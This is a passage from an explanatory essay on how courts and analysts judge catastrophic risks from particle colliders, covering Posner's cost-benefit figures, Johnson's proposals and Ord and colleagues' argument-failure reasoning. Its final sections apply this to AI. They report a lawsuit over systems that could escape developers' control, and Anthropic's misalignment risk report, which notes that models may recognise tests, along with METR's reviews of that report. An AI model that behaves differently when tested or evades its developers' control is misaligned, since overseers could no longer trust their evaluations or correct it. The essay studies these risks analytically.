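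If human survival has infinite value, the expected loss from running the collider is infinite for any probability of catastrophe above zero, even one in a trillion. If the probability is exactly zero, Johnson takes the expected loss to be zero. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean a probability of zero or a very small one.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, avoided this problem by giving extinction a finite price in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). As Johnson reports, he valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result to allow for future lives. This gave $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after he discounted it to present value. He assumed that RHIC had a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster each year, or about one in a million over ten years. He also valued its research at $250 million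 a year, a figure he said he had plucked "out of the air" and thought far too generous. After discounting, the calculation was:

$2.1 billion in benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

On these numbers, RHIC was not worth running. Johnson then raised the research benefit to $350 million a year, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and calculated a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten Posner's doubling for future lives, but including it would still leave a gain of about $0.95 billion. Small changes to Posner's guesses therefore reverse the result.

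The value of a life can change it much more. Workers' pay for dangerous jobs implies a value of about $5 million per life. Posner used a hundredth of that because he thought people would accept disproportionately little money for bearing a tiny risk. Johnson objected that a death is just as great a loss when it was unlikely. The table below keeps Posner's benefits and costs and changes only the value of human survival, using two larger values that Johnson calculated. The last column gives the probability of disaster over ten years at which RHIC would break even.

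| Value of human survival | Price of a one-in-a-million risk | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $500 trillion (Posner) | $500 million | 1 in 1.25 million |
| $30 quadrillion ($5 million for each person alive) | $30 billion | 1 in 75 million |
| $3.87 septillion ($129,000 per person per year for five billion years) | $3.87 quintillion | about 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Johnson even considered a value of zero, because American tort law awards no damages for death itself and a sudden end would leave nobody to grieve. He concluded that cost–benefit analysis is of little help in the case.

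That is too pessimistic. The theoretical estimate by Jaffe and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's lifetime, is low enough to justify running RHIC at every value in the table. The limit from Dar and colleagues, about two in a billion per year, is low enough only at Posner's value. A judge therefore needs to know how far to trust the smallest estimates. The calculation also needs a correction in RHIC's favour, because a judge deciding whether to let a finished machine start should ignore the money already spent on building it.

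### Judging the people behind the science

Johnson looked for a way for a judge to assess this trust without redoing the physics. One of his models was the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, which found that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that damaged the heat shield. Judges routinely question witnesses, read internal documents and decide whom to believe. Johnson wanted them to use these skills to look for defective theory, faulty work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence.

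A judge can assess the theory by asking how new it is and how quickly experts are revising it. John Ellis of CERN called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject", and the laboratories had changed their main argument about them twice in nine years. They had abandoned the claim that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but CERN had only supplemented the argument from Hawking radiation, which Johnson also lists as abandoned.

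Johnson is more persuasive about how CERN's claims became stronger. Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk, and CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, reported "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the group's work "proof" and said that it excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. Johnson found nothing in the original paper to justify the stronger language.

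Even if the theory is right, scientists can make mistakes in applying it. Adrian Kent found errors in how both major 1999 papers on RHIC interpreted their own risk figures. For the LHC, Johnson pointed out that Giddings and Mangano cited a single 2007 paper for five of their eight white dwarfs, so a flaw in that paper could leave only three. The astronomers probably did not expect anyone to use their measurements to judge a collider's safety, and might have checked them differently if they had. Johnson did not claim to have found a mistake, but he thought few people had both the training and the incentive to look for one.

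Credulity and neglect cover the ways honest people mislead themselves. Johnson discussed confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes, and groupthink, in which a close group values agreement over realistic judgment. In one of his examples, physicists searching for free quarks got results that closely matched the expected charges. The match disappeared in a blind reanalysis, in which a random offset hid the true values until the calculations were complete.

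Johnson thought CERN was highly vulnerable to groupthink because it depended on the LHC and belonged to a small, close community. Some of his evidence is thin. For example, at a talk at CERN in 2008, Ellis asked people to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson took the joke as a warning to dissenters.

Francesco Calogero's criticism carries more weight because he was a physicist describing his colleagues. Calogero, a theorist in Rome, had led the Pugwash Conferences, which campaign for nuclear disarmament, and had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on their behalf. In *Might a Laboratory Experiment Destroy Planet Earth?* (2000), as Johnson reports, he wrote that the RHIC reports sometimes seemed biased towards calming fears, and that most of the people he had discussed the matter with cared more about public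 relations than about presenting the facts with complete objectivity. He thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid linking them with the view that RHIC might be dangerous.

Calogero wanted people without a conflict of interest to assess such experiments. He suggested that a "blue team" make an objective assessment while a "red team" tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

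None of the reviews that Johnson examined met that standard. He says that three of RHIC's four reviewers were experimenters who planned to work there, which cannot be quite right because Jaffe and Wilczek were theorists. But the conflicts of interest at CERN are easy to document. CERN called its 2003 panel independent, although one of the six members worked there. All five members of the 2008 group came from CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper the group relied on, and Giddings had already secured a visiting position at CERN.

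Johnson compared CERN to a drug company that relied on its own employees to declare a medicine safe. Drug companies do run many of their own trials, but an outside regulator then examines the results, and CERN had no such regulator.

He worried that physicists might accept a larger risk than other people would, not that they would knowingly destroy the Earth. The first version of the RHIC review had described an upper limit of one in 5,000 on the risk, under one set of assumptions, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Individual physicists also had little reason to speak out. They would look foolish if they warned of a disaster that never came, and they could never show that they had been right if their warning stopped the machine.

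Johnson's later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, continues this approach by proposing ways for courts to reason qualitatively about such risks. It also warns that people can protect an experiment from challenge by manipulating how they frame the risk. The Münster court asked whether there was reason to doubt CERN's reports, which shows how much the framing can matter.

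### Would this stop safe research?

Johnson's four questions test whether a safety assurance is trustworthy, but not directly whether the experiment is dangerous. A harmless collider and a dangerous one could rely on equally new theories and have equally biased reviewers. Johnson would let a judge grant an injunction based on any one of the four questions. Since most people who understand a new experiment work in the field that will benefit from it, a judge could nearly always find a conflict of interest. Johnson wanted to prevent frivolous objectors from halting any research too complicated for a layperson, but his proposal does not do enough to stop them.

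A judge could require objectors to give a coherent account of the danger, as the German Constitutional Court did. If an objector did so, the judge could use Johnson's questions to decide how much weight to give the laboratory's answer. If the reviewers had a conflict of interest, the judge could pause the experiment only until outsiders had reviewed it, which would reduce the harm from a mistaken injunction.

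Johnson formally leaves the burden of proof with the plaintiff, who must still raise serious questions. But he lowers the standard of proof by letting evidence about the reviewers support an injunction even if the plaintiff cannot find an error in their physics. In practice, this comes close to shifting the burden, because a laboratory that has reviewed its own experiment would probably have to produce independent evidence of safety. *Winter* still requires the plaintiff to show that harm is likely, and evidence that CERN's reviewers were biased would not show that, though it would make their assurance less reliable.

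### The 2026 suit against AI developers

Johnson expected courts to face similar cases about other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and allege a public nuisance. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Unlike the colliders' opponents, they can quote the defendants' own warnings. Their complaint cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario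 Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Such warnings make the danger harder to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy, but the plaintiffs must still show that the companies' conduct is unlawful. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

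## How much does a safety argument prove if it may contain a mistake?

A safety argument may put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but the chance that the argument itself is wrong is usually much greater. Adrian Kent raised this problem in 2000 in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He pointed out that every limit on a risk depends on theoretical assumptions as well as observations. Anyone relying on a very low limit must therefore be extremely confident in all of those assumptions.

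In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg developed a general method for judging safety arguments that may contain mistakes, using the LHC as their test case. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied threats to human survival.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe, A for the safety argument being sound, and not-A for its being unsound (argument failure). A safety report can estimate only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the people deciding whether to run the experiment need P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

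The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is P(X|A)P(A). The chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens is P(X|not-A)P(not-A). Adding these gives the total:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. The total is:

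P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so a lower figure in the report would barely change the total. Even if the report had concluded that catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. That is a fair objection to raising an ordinary estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

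### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into theory, model and calculation. The theory supplies general principles, the model applies them to a particular system, and the calculations produce a number. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A theory can be adequate without being exactly true. Newton's mechanics is good enough to predict the path of an asteroid, but not the behaviour of an electron in an atom.

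"Probing the Improbable" gives Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a failure of theory. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, based on its temperature and how it conducts heat. It is actually about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo went wrong because of an error in its model. The designers understood the physics but left out the effect of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. This case is the most similar to the colliders because expert physicists made the mistake while knowing that lives were at stake.

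A calculation error can be much simpler. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to estimate how often arguments fail. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They took this as a sign that 1 in 1,000 was an optimistic value for P(not-A), the probability that an argument is flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

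Retractions are weak evidence about how often collider physics papers are wrong. Biomedical papers rely on different methods, and more than a third of retractions are due to misconduct, not honest error. Collider safety papers also face critics who look for flaws in order to stop a multibillion-dollar project, and few biomedical papers get that scrutiny. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that error rates differ between fields and may be lower in the hard sciences. They also cited hospital studies in which staff got drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, and guessed from this that a simple calculation has about a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake.

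These rates are also hard to use because many errors are harmless. In a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results had flaws, largely from rounding and copying. If every slip counts as argument failure, P(not-A) is high, but P(X|not-A) is low because most slips hardly affect the danger. If only an error that overturns the conclusion counts, P(not-A) is lower and P(X|not-A) is higher. Either definition works, but combining a failure rate from the first with a chance of catastrophe from the second would exaggerate the risk.

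### Mistakes in the collider arguments

The star argument of Dar and colleagues, which limited the strangelet risk at RHIC to two in a billion per year, has about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. Ord and colleagues wrote that this would easily overshadow the limit. But to get the chance of disaster from a flawed argument, the 0.3 per cent must be multiplied by P(X|not-A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. The result exceeds two in a billion only if P(X|not-A) is above about one in 1.5 million.

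*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) details mistakes in how the RHIC papers interpreted their own limits. The first version of the Brookhaven review described the limit from Dar and colleagues as 10⁸ times lower than safety required, but a limit 10⁸ times higher would have allowed RHIC to destroy the Earth within about five years.

The limit that the same version called comfortable, about one in 10,000, came from the Moon's survival. In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the reviewers might have reached this conclusion. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. If RHIC had only a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number would be about one, and the Moon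 would have had an e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a one in 10,000 risk.

The reviewers removed these descriptions after Kent criticised them. By his account, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003. Kent also mistakenly doubled the one in 10,000 limit to one in 5,000 in his published paper, and he corrected it only in 2015, after Eric Johnson queried the figure.

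### Survivors looking back

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival cannot show that such disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Even if disasters destroyed most planets, anyone still alive to study the question would see a long history without one.

For most disasters, there is a way around this. If strange matter had consumed Mercury or a distant star, people on Earth would still be alive to observe it, so the survival of other planets and stars is useful evidence. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them.

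Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay often wiped out regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was hit. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They used models of when habitable planets form to calculate, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years in any one place. They combined this with the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times more often than an accelerator, and got a limit of one in a trillion on the yearly risk from accelerators.

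Ord and colleagues considered this an important example of argument failure because RHIC had been running for five years before anyone fixed the gap. But they overstated the flaw's scope. It mainly affected the vacuum-decay argument, since the strangelet argument from exploding stars used evidence from elsewhere in the universe.

Kent thought the correction was also wrong. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he argued that if disasters strike planets only after they form, a planet that forms late is as likely to survive to a given age as one that forms early, so its formation date gives no information about the danger. This is right for strangelets and black holes. But vacuum decay would also prevent planets from forming later in the region it destroyed, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument most for vacuum decay.

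Kent's other objection weakens the one-in-a-trillion figure more. Under the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, natural disasters would be only ten times as frequent as accelerator disasters, rather than a thousand times. This would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year.

### Why several arguments are better than one

A second safety argument helps if it can still succeed when the first one fails. If two arguments are fully independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

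Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their safety case for the LHC on separate arguments from evaporation, electric charge and the survival of dense stars.

These arguments are only partly independent. Neither the argument from evaporation nor the one from dense stars would rule out Rainer Plaga's slowly evaporating black hole. If two arguments share an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, however carefully physicists check everything else.

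### The test for the LHC

Neither P(not-A) nor P(X|not-A) is known for the LHC, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of deaths people might accept. They took the world's population as 6.5 billion and ignored future generations. If l is the highest acceptable number of expected deaths, then:

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ l

P(X) is at least as large as the part that comes from argument failure, so:

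P(X|not-A)P(not-A) ≤ l ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × l

With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues assumed that P(not-A) was one in 10,000, which they thought generous to CERN. P(X|not-A) must therefore be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴, or 0.15 per cent.

They called it "overly bold" to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word. They did not claim that the LHC was dangerous, but they wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to estimate the missing quantities.

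Some readers worried that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Physicists have, however, described specific ways a collider could cause a disaster. The risks might still partly cancel, because research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, as Kent noted.

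The reasoning also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Ord and colleagues accepted this and supposed that there was a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their first example, the risk would then be:

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still a hundred times the reported figure. Their paper contains at least one small error, calling the lost spacecraft the Mars Climate Observer. Like most errors, it doesn't affect the argument.

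### If the argument fails, how likely is disaster?

The most serious objection concerns P(X|not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw removes one reason for thinking the danger is small, but it doesn't create a danger. People should then believe whatever they should have believed without the argument, and if disaster was extremely unlikely to begin with, it still is.

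A strangelet disaster, for example, requires all four conditions the Brookhaven reviewers thought unlikely. Suppose each condition had a one in 100 chance of being met, independently of the others. P(X|not-A) would then be 10⁻⁸. With P(not-A) at one in 10,000, argument failure would add only 10⁻¹² to the risk, or about 0.007 expected deaths, far below the limit of 1,000.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. He objects to the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone gives an implausible claim a probability such as 1 per cent, without new evidence, and relies on the enormous stakes to make the claim important. He argues that people can invent endless strong claims about the future, and that most of these must have tiny probabilities because they contradict each other. He does not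 discuss *Probing the Improbable* or colliders, but his criticism would apply to the value of one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues assumed for P(X|not-A), only as an illustration, in their first example.

The objection considerably weakens their case against the LHC, but it does not remove the problem. The reasons for thinking strangelets unlikely come from much the same physics as the safety argument, so a fundamental error in that physics could undermine both. The four conditions may also be linked, in which case multiplying their probabilities would give too low a figure. Physicists' first impressions of what is plausible can also change quickly, as they did about black holes at colliders between 1999 and 2001.

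The disagreement is therefore partly about the burden of proof. Ord and colleagues want a substantive argument before anyone assumes that P(X|not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, is low, while Thorstad's reasoning would require one for assuming that it is high. A collider disaster would require specific and demanding conditions, which is a reason to start with a low estimate, though not one as low as the smallest published estimates.

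### How small must the risk be?

Even a perfectly reliable estimate would not settle whether an experiment should go ahead. Kent complained that scientists had hardly ever discussed what risk of global catastrophe would be acceptable. One exception was Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or oceans had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the project, suspected Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

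Kent calculated that the main limit from Dar and colleagues allows a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance over ten years of killing six billion people, or 120 expected deaths. He argued that this is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, and that no government would have approved RHIC on those terms. Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent's reasoning is sound if the limit is the only evidence of safety, which is the case he set out to examine. But 120 is an upper bound on expected deaths, and Kent accepted that the true risk was probably zero.

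Kent then looked for a standard in existing policy. British rules for radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of serious harm below one in a million, typically for accidents that would kill fewer than ten people. Killing everyone on Earth would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require a yearly risk well below 10⁻¹⁵. He also estimated that 10¹⁷ people might live over the next billion years if humanity survives. Counting these people would make extinction another ten million times worse and lower the limit to 10⁻²².

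These limits are open to dispute because Kent took them from an unusually strict area of policy, and he conceded that they leave out the benefits of research. He rejected the much looser "asteroid test", which people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed. This test would accept an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent argued that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

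A single safety argument could hardly show that a risk is within Kent's limits. If the probability that the argument is flawed, P(not-A), is one in 10,000, then the probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not-A), must be below 10⁻¹¹ to keep the yearly risk below 10⁻¹⁵. A laboratory would need either several independent arguments or very strong reasons to think disaster unlikely from the start.

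In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before a warning deserves attention. Wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe does far more harm than investigating a false one, so he places a heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the warning. He compares this to criminal trials, where the prosecution has the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so harmful.

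Price applied this to AI, criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and focus on present harms. He thought the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading AI researchers' concerns with the necessary confidence. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per ten million flights. A one-in-ten-million risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, so this limit is far more permissive than Kent's.

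Price's principle is easier to defend as a reason to investigate a danger than as a reason to ban an activity. If it justified bans, anyone could stop any activity by warning of a large enough disaster. Price accepted that this concern was reasonable and answered that decision-makers must rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible. He added that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

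### A safety argument for AI models

AI developers now publish safety arguments of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the danger of misalignment, which is when an AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One is that severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that the company has considered enough of the ways a model could cause harm. An error in that second claim would resemble the one at Castle Bravo, where the designers' model left out something important. The report also lists reasons it may be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

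In October, three researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing.

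In Ord and colleagues' terms, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's argument might well be unsound, but that catastrophe was unlikely even if it was. The second judgement depends on unchanging laws of nature in the case of a collider, but for AI it depends on what the models cannot yet do, so it becomes less reassuring as they improve.

METR has also questioned Anthropic's reasoning about a different danger, the automation of research by AI. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an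 early-warning threshold.
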